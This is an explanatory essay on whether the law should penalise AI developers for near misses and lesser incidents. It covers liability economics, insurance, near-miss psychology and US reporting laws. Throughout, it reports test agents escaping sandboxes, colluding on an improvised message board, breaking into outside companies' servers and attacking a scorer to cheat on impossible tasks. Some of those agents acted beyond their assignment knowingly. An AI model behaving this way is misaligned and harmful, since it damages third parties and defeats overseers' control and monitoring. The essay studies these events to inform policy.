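# Legal Consequences for AI Near Misses Before a Catastrophe

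## Near misses, lesser incidents and the events of 2026

Most legal systems hold companies to account after they cause harm. Someone injured by a faulty product can sue the maker, and the prospect of paying damages gives other makers a reason to be careful. Artificial intelligence strains this arrangement because some researchers and AI companies expect it to become capable of catastrophic harm, too large for the company responsible to pay for. Between April and July 2026, AI systems being tested at two leading American developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, escaped the environments meant to contain them and entered other organisations' computers, though they did little damage. These events added urgency to an existing debate over whether the law should penalise an AI company for a small or harmless accident because a far worse one was possible.

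### Three outcomes of the same carelessness

Suppose a blasting contractor skips a safety check and a charge throws rock much too far. The rock may land on an empty road, break the windscreen of a parked car or hit a full bus. The contractor is equally careless in each case, and the difference in harm is due to luck.

The rock on the empty road is a near miss, an event that could readily have caused serious harm but caused none. The broken windscreen is a lesser incident, one that caused real but limited harm and revealed a risk of much greater harm. The bus crash represents the catastrophe, though the catastrophes that worry AI researchers would be far larger.

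Writers on AI do not all use these terms this way. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, follow the older safety literature. They divide incidents into "harm events" and near misses, which are events that could have led to harm but did not. They separate both from hazards, which are flaws in a system that have not yet produced any event. Under this scheme, a weak spot in a test environment is a hazard, and an AI system's escape through it without causing damage is a near miss. They add that there was no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025.

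Some legal scholars use "near miss" to include events that did a modest amount of harm, because those events still fell short of catastrophe. Others prefer "warning shot", which can describe an event with or without victims. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) uses that term for the company's own accident. Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the accident for the research organisation METR, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that it was a major warning shot and might be the last.

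Whether an event is called a near miss or a lesser incident has practical consequences. If a rock breaks a windscreen, the owner can sue, but if it lands on an empty road nobody has a claim, so any legal response has to take a form other than compensation.

### What the law can do, and when

Legal consequences differ in how much harm they require. Compensatory damages, which make good a claimant's loss, require the most. *Panel* (Keith, 2026) reports on a Congressional panel whose speakers included Aaron Rieke, a former official of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency. The panel started from the ordinary law of negligence. A claimant generally has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable precautions, that the claimant suffered an injury the law recognises, and that the failure caused the injury. A claim over a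 near miss fails on the third requirement, however reckless the conduct. Punitive damages, which a court adds to compensation to punish or deter, usually depend on a successful claim for some underlying injury, so they may be available after a lesser incident but rarely after a near miss.

Strict liability removes one of these requirements. Under that doctrine, which American courts apply to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting, a defendant is liable for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, argues that courts or state legislatures should extend it to advanced AI, partly because judges and juries would no longer have to work out from cutting-edge research what reasonable care looks like. He concedes that courts have traditionally reserved the doctrine for risks of physical injury and property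 damage, not data theft. Even if they extended it, a claimant would still have to show harm.

To obtain a civil fine, by contrast, a regulator or government lawyer has to prove that a rule was breached, often without having to show that there was a victim. Rieke pointed to the FTC's power over unfair or deceptive business practices, and stressed that such a case would concern the company's conduct and not the model's. An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it. Because it concerns the future, a credible threat of harm can be enough to obtain one.

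Criminal prosecution depends on state of mind. The panellists warned against attributing criminal intent to a developer merely because its AI agent (a model that acts on its own through other software) did something unlawful, although some criminal statutes require only recklessness.

The mildest consequence is a duty to report an incident or to investigate it. Wei and Heim found that by July 2025 only China and the European Union had adopted reporting mandates for general-purpose AI. California and New York, which had bills pending at the time, have since passed laws. The Decoder reported that METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in more depth. Ideally, independent researchers would do this, looking for the cause in how the company trained and deployed the model.

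All of these consequences differ from rules that apply before anything goes wrong. An inspector who finds a blasting contractor working without the required exclusion zone can fine the contractor even if no rock has flown. Lawyers call this kind of regulation *ex ante* and call liability for a completed harm *ex post*. People who write rules have to know in advance which precautions matter, and Wei and Heim note that audits before a model's release may miss capabilities that emerge only afterwards. Liability doesn't require that foresight, but it applies after the damage is done.

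An early penalty, which is any legal consequence that attaches to a near miss or a lesser incident, falls between the two. Something has already happened, so a court or regulator has facts to examine, but the harm that justifies the penalty is still only possible. The events of 2026 give a detailed example of the kind of facts that would be available.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into part of the production systems of Hugging Face, which runs an online repository of AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran the test in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and switched off certain safeguards so that the scores would reflect the models' full ability. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model, and some came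 from GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has since released.

The trouble started two months earlier. According to the technical report OpenAI published on August 26, an agent in a training run on May 8 received a task that depended on files it could not reach, and it tried and failed to get around the restriction. On May 12, another agent that lacked a file left a note asking for it on an internal server that agents used to install software. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the server became a message board OpenAI had not planned. By May 26, agents had used information from the board to get onto the internet without permission.

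OpenAI's staff saw parts of this. One internal team noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access in late May. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, responders traced it to agents in an ExploitGym run, and the staff on call advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On July 4 the agents' activity crashed the server. OpenAI took it offline, discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of it, closed the gaps it had found and restarted its cybersecurity tests on July 7. The managers who handled the crash did not understand what the message board meant.

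If events had stopped there, they would have been near misses, or almost, since the crash did some harm to OpenAI but none to outsiders. An earlier episode is harder to classify. On May 26, agents doing unrelated work picked up login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online, and used them to create a repository on the site. OpenAI found no evidence linking this to the July intrusion. Whether it was a near miss depends on whether the unauthorised use of a stranger's account is a harm in itself or only if it has further consequences. The same question arises for several other incidents of 2026.

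On July 8 agents set up a new message board and regained access to the internet. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, sent three researchers to study what happened next, and METR published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, all meant to work in isolation. Roughly 1,200 of them used the board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files by July 13, and about 700 later took part in the attack. OpenAI's report gave no count, but the company accepted METR's figure, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

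The attack ran from July 11 to July 13. The agents used exposed credentials and previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software to run their own code on 41 of the company's production servers and take full control of at least one machine. They obtained production credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset. Along the way, agents had broken into an application run by a customer of Modal, another cloud company. After July 13 they turned back to OpenAI's network, and by July 19 they had administrator access to one of its research clusters.

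Hugging Face detected the intrusion first. It disclosed the breach on July 16 in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), without knowing whose agents were responsible, and reported it to law enforcement. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether the breach had affected its own data. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, an internal alert followed on July 19, and evidence emerged on July 20 that the attackers were OpenAI's agents. OpenAI publicly admitted this on July 21, about a week after the attack ended.

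The delay matters to any legal judgement of the company's care, and so does OpenAI's admission that it had not switched on an existing monitoring system for these tests. The system monitors chain of thought, the reasoning text that models write as they work. OpenAI says the version it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate benefits from hindsight, since OpenAI improved its monitoring after studying this incident. Still, a company that admits it left an effective precaution unused has come close to describing a failure of reasonable care.

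Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had tampered with the public models and datasets on its site, and it verified that the software it distributes was clean. Other developers build on what they download from the site, so a corrupted file could have spread well beyond one company. When it made its disclosure, Hugging Face was still checking whether the agents had reached any partner or customer data. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data or on its products. No person directed the attack, and The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, as saying that he saw "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part.

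The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Many of the tasks were impossible to solve as intended, and the agents' reasoning text shows that they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the string that proves success on each task and to fail them for cheating. The attack was pointless because OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check. Early press accounts said the agents broke in to steal the answers to the examination, but METR concluded that they mostly did not need the answers, because within hours of setting up the board they had worked out how to generate the strings themselves. OpenAI's summary puts more weight on agents looking up solutions online, though it also describes their worry about the scorer.

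Some agents noted in their reasoning that the attack lay outside their assignment and joined in anyway, while a few declined. METR's evidence is limited because its investigators spent six days at OpenAI, worked from about 1,300 transcripts that the company supplied, and delegated much of the reading to AI tools that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the text, although METR states that, except where noted, nothing important to its conclusions was lost.

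Under the definitions above, the intrusion was a lesser incident because it caused actual harm. Hugging Face lost control of private data and had to rebuild compromised machines, replace credentials and hire outside forensic specialists. That harm was small compared with what the same access might have allowed. Forlini compares the intrusion with a similar attack on a bank or a hospital.

### Other incidents of the same year

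OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to search its own records. Paganini (2026), in *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations*, reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs. It found three in which Claude had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations, and it published the result on July 30 in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026). The cause here was a misconfigured test, in which the targets were supposed to be fictional. The three models involved responded differently from one another to signs that the targets were real. All three cases are lesser incidents if intrusion counts as harm, as most owners of a computer system would say it does.

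The evidence for the Australian case is weaker. California's attorney general sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that its models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. No court has yet ruled on the allegations. The attorney general also mentions attacks on foreign government databases that hold sensitive health information. If the allegation is true, this too was a lesser incident, though perhaps more serious than the break-in at Hugging Face, since a leaked health record can't be replaced the way a password can.

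Porcaro cites a report by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. According to the report, a model tried to break into the institute's test infrastructure during an evaluation to find the answers to an impossible task. The attempt affected no one outside the institute, which makes it a clear near miss.

Google and Meta face the same problem. METR has documented dozens of further incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder, and an OpenAI spokesperson told CBS News that every major AI lab had identified the challenge. A test breach at Google or Meta would also count as a near miss if the model stayed within the developer's own systems and as a lesser incident if it got into someone else's.

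### Whether to penalise

One answer is to impose penalties now. Porcaro observes that the data taken in the OpenAI case was "fairly benign" and that more sensitive targets are easy to imagine. He expects stiff financial penalties to produce better safeguards than voluntary meetings would. Events before the Hugging Face attack lend him some support. Warnings reached OpenAI's staff in May, June and early July, but none brought consequences from outside the company, and testing continued. However, strict liability, the remedy he proposes, would not have covered those warnings, because nobody outside the company had yet suffered a loss. The law could have reached them only through a fine, a court order or a duty to report.

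The other answer is to hold back on penalties, so that companies keep reporting accidents and doing useful work. Wei and Heim point out that a voluntary reporting scheme meant to help an industry learn will fail if those who report expect a fine, and that regulators in other industries rarely manage to make one system serve both learning and punishment. The tests are also useful, since OpenAI runs them to find out what a model can do before deciding which safeguards it needs. After July, without a court order, the company paused some training, kept its largest planned training run on hold and tightened its monitoring, at what it calls significant cost.

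Supporters and opponents of early penalties mainly disagree about how companies would behave under a threat that most of them have not yet faced. Anthropic searched its records within days of a competitor's admission and published what it found. Supporters would say that a company that risked a fine would have searched sooner or built a better test, while opponents doubt that it would have searched at all.

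## Why penalties after a catastrophe may come too late

Supporters of early penalties generally accept that liability works for ordinary accidents, but they argue that it fails for the largest ones, mostly for arithmetic reasons.

### How the threat of damages encourages care

If the blasting contractor's work carries a 10 percent chance each year of an accident that costs the neighbours $1 million, the expected harm (the harm multiplied by its probability) is $100,000 a year. A $20,000 barrier would halve the chance and so reduce the expected harm by $50,000. A $60,000 upgrade to the barrier would cut the remaining 5 percent chance to 2 percent, reducing the expected harm by only another $30,000. A contractor that has to pay for all the harm it causes will buy the barrier and skip the upgrade. That is also the best result for the contractor and the neighbours combined, because the upgrade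 costs more than the harm it is expected to prevent.

The economist Steven Shavell gave this reasoning a general form in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Let x be what a company spends on care, p(x) the chance of an accident at that level of spending, and L the loss if an accident happens. The best level of care minimizes x + p(x)L. At that level, the last dollar spent on care reduces the expected harm by one dollar. If a court makes the company pay L after every accident, the company has its own reason to find that level, so the court doesn't need to work it out.

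Liability is attractive for AI because developers know far more than regulators about how their systems fail. Gabriel Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, an essay for the magazine Noema, argues that liability is the way to make them use that knowledge. According to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, a company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to test for risks and build protections before it releases a model. Developers have also argued for liability. Weil describes a letter in which Anthropic, opposing a 2024 California safety bill as it then stood, asked lawmakers to rely on "holding companies responsible for causing actual catastrophes" rather than on enforcement before any harm.

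### When the company cannot pay

The argument assumes that the company can pay L. Shavell considers what happens when it can't, and his simplest example is a person with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. For that person, a $100,000 judgment is no worse than a $30,000 one, since either takes everything they have. The legal term for such a person is judgment-proof, which Shavell applies to anyone who could pay only part of what they would owe.

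Suppose an AI company worth $100 billion is about to release a model with a 0.2 percent chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $2 billion. The company cannot lose more than the $100 billion it is worth, so its own expected loss is $200 million, a tenth of the expected harm.

This distorts two decisions. A safety measure that halved the chance of disaster would prevent $1 billion of expected harm but save the company only $100 million. If the measure cost $500 million, the company would turn it down, even though the benefit is twice the cost. The company would also release the model too readily. It would go ahead if it expected to earn $1 billion from the release, even though the expected harm to everyone else would be $2 billion. Shavell's own example is an electricity company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses.

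A company's incentive to take precautions also depends on the type of liability. Under strict liability, a company that buys the safety measure still pays if disaster strikes, so the measure removes only half of its $200 million expected loss. Under negligence, a company that takes reasonable care owes nothing, so the measure removes the whole loss. If the measure cost $150 million, the company would buy it under negligence but not under strict liability. At $500 million, it would refuse under either. Shavell concludes that the judgment-proof problem is less severe under negligence. This is a difficulty for Weil and Porcaro, who both want strict liability for advanced AI. Weil answers that negligence courts ask too little, because they would ask whether the developer ran the standard tests but rarely whether it should have trained or released the model at all. On his view, negligence gives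 a stronger incentive only for precautions that a court would think to demand.

The problem also depends on how large the company is. Each row below assumes the same 0.2 percent chance of disaster.

| Harm if disaster strikes | Expected harm to others | Expected loss to a company worth $100 billion | Expected loss to a company worth $2 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |
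| $1 trillion | $2 billion | $200 million | $2 billion |
| $10 trillion | $20 billion | $200 million | $4 billion |

The $2 trillion column is plausible. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* relayed a Reuters report that Anthropic might sell shares to the public at about that valuation. A company of that size has as much to lose from a $1 trillion disaster as others do, at least in theory. If the harm exceeded the company's value, it would again lose less than others. If courts set damages at $10 million a death, a million deaths would total $10 trillion.

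A market valuation also overstates what victims could collect. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, points out that younger AI companies' assets are mostly intangible, such as algorithms and a brand, and that their staff can leave. Investors value such a company for profits it has not yet made, and a disaster would put those profits in doubt.

Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, nevertheless doubts that inability to pay is the industry's main problem. He judged that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could survive a sudden $20 billion liability, roughly the most that one company can insure against. He thought many start-ups probably could not, and that OpenAI and Anthropic might be able to raise the money. He thinks the race for market share distorts decisions more. His gut feeling is that the chief executives of OpenAI and xAI wouldn't act much differently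 if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents.

That is an intuition, and $20 billion is small compared with the harms in the table. He also reports strong evidence from studies of environmental damage that companies unable to pay for harm take less care. But if he is right about the race, raising the penalty for a future catastrophe would have little effect even on a company that could pay it, because its managers are thinking about the next few months. A penalty that arrives within those months would be harder to discount, though a company afraid of falling behind might equally treat it as one more cost of staying in the race.

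### Insurers and courts

Insurance could in principle make a company pay for its risks before anything went wrong. An insurer would charge a yearly premium based on the expected harm and lower it when the company took more care. But a judgment-proof company has little reason to buy cover. If Shavell's person with $30,000 insures against a $100,000 loss, seven-tenths of the premium pays for losses that would otherwise fall on somebody else. The law could make insurance compulsory, and Shavell finds that this works when insurers can see how careful their customers are. When they cannot, he warns, compulsory cover may make customers less careful, because they no longer have even the $30,000 at stake.

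AI developers may also be unable to buy insurance against a catastrophe. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic warned investors that no single insurer, and possibly not even the whole industry, might have "sufficient capacity or expertise" to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The warning appeared in the registration statement for its share offering, which Anthropic filed in October 2026 and amended on November 10. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* reports that Anthropic also said it might be unable to obtain some AI cover on reasonable terms, or at all. Four advocacy groups quoted the warning the week of the amendment in Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, a lawsuit against five AI developers.

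Companies that sell shares routinely list every risk their lawyers can think of, so the warning alone proves little, but other figures support it. Trout estimates that American property and casualty insurers together hold about $1.1 trillion to absorb losses of every kind, and the disaster in the worked example would consume nearly all of it. In October 2025, The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*, citing the Financial Times, reported that OpenAI had only about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. Insurers have since been excluding AI from ordinary policies. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* counted 2,369 generative AI exclusions that insurers had filed across 49 American states by mid-2026.

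The worst catastrophes might leave no court to award damages or impose a fine. Weil notes that nobody could sue over human extinction, and that a smaller catastrophe might still disrupt society so badly that the legal system stopped working. Even a rich company that foresaw such an outcome would have no legal penalty to fear from it.

Shavell lists several remedies besides insurance. The law can bar companies with too few assets from the activity, extend liability to shareholders or parent companies, regulate safety directly, or threaten managers with prison. He considers all of them imperfect. His list does not include a penalty for a small accident that came close to being a large one. Weil would add that penalty as extra damages, which a court would award while the company could still pay.

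In the worked example, suppose the $100 billion company has a 5 percent chance of a lesser incident before any catastrophe. A $1 billion penalty that was certain to follow that incident would raise the company's expected loss by $50 million, from $200 million to $250 million. Closing the whole $1.8 billion gap would take a $36 billion penalty, which no regulator is likely to impose for an event that hurt few people or none. An early penalty of realistic size would therefore have to work mainly by some means other than raising expected loss, and its supporters point to what people learn from it.

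### Who learns from an early penalty

A penalty for a near miss should first teach the company involved. When OpenAI's on-call staff let the ExploitGym run continue in June, stopping it would have had an obvious downside, while continuing seemed to have none. If regulators fined companies for escapes, on-call staff could weigh the risk of a fine against the downside of stopping, and safety teams could cite the amount when asking for money or a delay.

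If a court or regulator found OpenAI careless for leaving its monitoring system off, every other developer would learn that the law expects this precaution and would have a reason to switch on its own system. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that negligence law can push AI companies towards stronger testing and controls, much as it has in computer security. He also thinks courts that regard AI as socially useful are unlikely to impose strict liability on its makers under current law. Without strict liability, a claimant would have to prove carelessness. Standards of reasonable care are still emerging, so each early decision would help to settle them.

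Fines for near misses would give investors something to include in their forecasts. Warnings alone seem to have had little effect on them. Anthropic told buyers that its technology could pose catastrophic or existential risks, yet its offering reportedly drew orders for six times the available shares, according to Bloomberg Law. A developer that had paid a large fine might have to pay more to raise money, and its investors might ask how it supervises its tests. A token fine would have the opposite effect, since investors could reasonably conclude that escapes cost developers little.

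Insurers need loss history to set prices, and they have very little for AI. A few penalties, with published findings about what went wrong, would help them decide which customers to charge more and which safeguards to require. The penalties might also lead insurers to refuse cover altogether. National Law Review compares AI with cyber risk, which insurers first covered unintentionally, then excluded, and only later developed a market in dedicated policies for.

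Legislators would learn from near-miss cases whether the existing law works. A contested case brings out documents and testimony that a company would not publish voluntarily. If the case fails because no rule covered the conduct, legislators know what the law is missing. Weil suggests that governments may need to require approval of advanced models before release, as the US Food and Drug Administration does for medicines, if there turn out to be strong reasons to think small warning incidents are unlikely.

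Much of this happened in 2026 without any penalty. OpenAI published a technical report, Anthropic searched its test records, and more than a dozen state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve its documents. Publicity was enough to inform rivals and lawmakers. A penalty adds a dollar amount and an official finding of fault, but these are useful only if they are roughly right. A regulator who misjudged an incident would mislead investors, insurers and competitors. Companies may also disclose less if they expect to be penalized for what they reveal.

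### Learning from near misses without a penalty

The signalling argument would be much weaker if companies learned enough from near misses by themselves, but research on other industries suggests that they often don't. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008), students, NASA employees and NASA contractors rated a project manager whose decisions had led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. The decisions were comparable, and only chance had prevented failure in the near miss. Participants rated the manager who had the near miss about as highly as the successful one, and well above the one who failed.

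In a later experiment, Dillon and Tinsley gave two groups the same data on past failures and gave one of them an extra paragraph about near misses. That group tended to choose the riskier option. The researchers' explanation is that people distinguish poorly between calculated risk and the risk they feel, so they felt safer even though the calculated risk had not fallen. Nobody's job or money was at stake in these exercises, so they are better evidence of how people tend to think than of what a company with engineers and lawyers would do.

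Near misses can also make people more cautious. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, studied hazards that included hurricanes and oil rigs in the path of a storm. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen became complacent, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions. This is perhaps the best psychological argument for an early penalty, because a company that has just paid a fine will find it hard to describe the event as a success. An honest internal report could have the same effect for less money.

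*Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) analysed the safety records of 64 American commercial airlines from 1990 to 2007. Accidents were rare, and the industry's fatality rate had fallen to 0.003 per 100 million passengers, but small errors were common. Madsen said in a university release carried by Newswise that somebody makes a potentially hazardous error on 68 percent of commercial flights. The airlines improved after their own accidents and those of other airlines, but they improved after near misses only when the danger was obvious.

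Claims Journal's *Airlines Aren't Learning Enough From Near Misses* (2016) reports that airlines took a fire on board or ice on the wings seriously, because these had caused crashes before. They were much less concerned about a plane that rolled on the runway when it should have been standing still, because that had not yet caused an accident. Madsen added that airlines watch near misses more closely than any other industry. This is discouraging for AI, which has no past catastrophe to make a particular kind of near miss look dangerous. By the airlines' standard, almost every AI escape so far would get little attention, like the rolling plane.

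The study did not compare near misses that led to a penalty with those that did not, so it cannot show that fines would have helped. It shows only that even a careful industry learned less from near misses than from accidents.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's conduct in 2026 is the closest thing to a test involving an AI developer. Before July 11, the company treated the warnings much as the airlines treated the rolling plane. Even the server crash of July 4 delayed its tests by only three days.

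OpenAI changed its behaviour after the attack on Hugging Face. On August 18, it announced that it had paused some reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successes, for two weeks on models it was preparing for release. According to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026), it also delayed its largest planned training run until August 28. These delays set the company back in its race with other AI developers.

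On September 20, a little over three weeks after the restart, another escape occurred. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent in a training run had slipped past a filter on internet addresses and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run. Within days it said it was pausing all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models, and would resume training only when confident of additional safeguards. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to the discovery that agents had probed American government websites over the summer.

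Opponents of early penalties can fairly cite OpenAI's response in September. Consulting a chatbot harmed nobody, as far as the reports show, yet the company reacted more strongly than it had to far more serious warnings in June. The airline study would predict this, because the new escape resembled an incident that had already gone badly wrong. On this reading, one painful incident short of a catastrophe was enough to teach OpenAI to take near misses seriously.

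That reading calls for caution. The lesson came from an incident that harmed Hugging Face, and it did not prevent the September escape. Attorneys general were also asking OpenAI for documents and the press was following each disclosure, so nobody can say how the company would have behaved with no prospect of legal trouble. The pauses were voluntary, so OpenAI alone decided when each would end. If the airline study is a guide, the lesson may also be limited to agents escaping from tests and not extend to other kinds of failure that have yet to hurt anyone.

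### Luck and fairness

Some people would favour early penalties even if companies learned nothing from them. Imagine two developers that run the same test with the same monitoring switched off. The first developer's agents break into a server that holds old test data, and the second developer's agents shut down a hospital. Under ordinary liability, the first developer pays almost nothing and the second may go bankrupt, although both were equally careless.

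The philosopher David Lewis examined a criminal version of this puzzle in *The Punishment that Leaves Something to Chance* (1989). Two people each try to kill someone. One succeeds, the other fails because the victim happens to move, and the law punishes the killer more severely. Lewis imagines a state that openly sentences everyone who attempts murder to a lottery, in which the chance of the full punishment matches the chance that the attempt would succeed. He suggests that existing practice is a disguised version of this lottery, with the outcome of the attempt serving as the draw. He stops short of calling it unjust, because equally guilty people run an equal risk of punishment.

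That defence depends on the loser bearing the full penalty. A murderer who loses the lottery serves the sentence, but a developer that causes a $1 trillion disaster pays only what it has, and the victims bear the rest of the loss. So no company bears the full penalty after a catastrophe to make up for those that escape punishment after a near miss.

Shavell later argued in *Deterrence and the Punishment of Attempts* (1990) that punishing failed attempts as well as successful ones makes punishment more likely. This matters most for deterrence when the punishment for the completed harm cannot be raised, as with a judgment-proof company, which cannot pay more than it owns. The comparison with AI near misses is imperfect because an attempt involves an intention to do harm, and nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic intended a break-in. But the law also punishes some carelessness that harms no one, such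 as drunk driving on an empty road.

One reply is that outcomes are not pure luck, because they are evidence of how large the risk was. Suppose half of all developers run a 10 percent risk of disaster and half run a 1 percent risk. If a disaster happens, the odds are ten to one that a high-risk developer caused it. A court that knows only that harm occurred therefore has good reason to think worse of the developer responsible. In the Hugging Face case, a defender of OpenAI could point out that the agents were trying to understand a scoring program and left the public models alone. On this view, the damage was small because of the agents' goal, and a comparison with a hospital overstates the danger. A critic would answer that OpenAI had not chosen that goal and did not know about it until the attack was over. Either way, the escape is evidence that containment was weak, so this reply supports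 a smaller penalty for a near miss than for a disaster, but still a penalty.

Another reply is that damages, on a common view of private law, exist to repair a wrong one party has done to another. If an AI agent could have entered a hospital's network and didn't, the hospital has lost nothing, and a payment to it would be a windfall. This is a serious objection to letting people sue over near misses that did them no harm. It has less force against a fine, which goes to the state, or an order to fix the test environment, which involves no payment.

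## Defining an AI near miss in law

A law that authorizes a fine, or an order to fix a test environment, must define the events that trigger it. Catastrophes are easy to define because investigators can count the deaths and add up the losses, but a near miss has none to count. If a rock falls onto an empty road, it matters only because it could have hit a bus, so a legislature that wants to fine the contractor responsible has to describe harm that didn't happen.

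### What might have happened

Suppose a bus occupies the spot where the rock landed for six seconds in every ten minutes. If the same blast happened at a random moment, the chance of hitting a bus would be 6 in 600, or 1 percent. At rush hour, with a bus every minute, it would be 6 in 60, or 10 percent. If the contractor blasted only at three in the morning, when no buses run, it would be zero. The estimate depends on the imagined circumstances, even though the rock and the carelessness are the same in each case.

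The philosopher David Lewis gave an influential account of statements about what would have happened in *Counterfactuals* (1973). Roughly, "if the bus had been there, people would have died" is true when people die in the imagined situations that include the bus but are otherwise most like what really happened. Lewis accepted that similarity is vague and shifts with context. A company facing a fine, however, would want to know in advance which similarities the court will count.

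A statute covering events that "could have" caused a catastrophe would leave a judge to choose among hypothetical versions of an event. In the attack on Hugging Face, for example, the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer. Agents with the same aim might have attacked a hospital instead, copied some files and perhaps broken something. Agents with a different aim might have altered the public models that other developers build on. If Hugging Face had noticed more slowly, the agents would have had more time to do either.

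Lawmakers often write "increased risk," which can mean either that an incident added to the danger or that it revealed danger that already existed. An agent that copies a dangerous model to an outside server adds to the danger, while one that escapes from a weak sandbox mostly reveals a weakness that was already there. If a statute doesn't specify which meaning applies, every escape could lead to a dispute over whether it increased risk.

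### The American state laws

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it requires them to report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. According to the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), part of a database of AI legislation, the term covers four things:

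- unauthorized access to, or changing or copying of, a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) "that results in death or bodily injury";
- harm "resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk";
- loss of control of a model "causing death or bodily injury";
- a model that uses "deceptive techniques" on its developer to undermine the developer's "controls or monitoring", other than in a test meant to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

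A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's work will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades its developer's or user's control, or commits a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight. A fall in share value does not count as property damage.

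The harm requirements have odd results. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of OpenAI's best model and nobody was hurt, OpenAI would not have to report the theft under the category that covers weights. OpenAI would have to report an incident in which a model slipped out of control and injured one technician. A second definition in the same act, which helps decide which employees its whistleblower rules protect, also counts weight thefts that cause property damage.

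A developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report need only give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model.

Only the Attorney General can sue for a penalty, which is capped at $1 million per violation. Only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue can be penalized, so the maximum for one violation is always less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. They are liable for failing to report, making misleading statements or departing from their own published safety frameworks. A developer that loses control of a model and reports it on time owes no penalty for the loss of control itself.

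New York and Illinois adopted the same four categories. The table's New York terms come from the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, and its Illinois terms from the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
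| Deadline to report | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after determining, or having facts to support a reasonable belief, that an incident occurred | 72 hours after having facts to support a reasonable belief |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
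| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| First anonymised public summary | From January 2027 | From January 2028 | By January 2029 |

The "reasonable belief" wording matters more than the shorter deadline. A Californian developer could argue that it had not "discovered" a critical safety incident until its lawyers concluded that one had occurred. In New York and Illinois, the reporting period starts once the company knows enough to suspect one. Neither state's deadline affected the events of July 2026. New York's act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to IRMI, an insurance publisher. In a statement from Illinois Senate Democrats, the sponsor of SB 315 presents the bill as signed law, but several of its duties begin only in 2027 or 2028.

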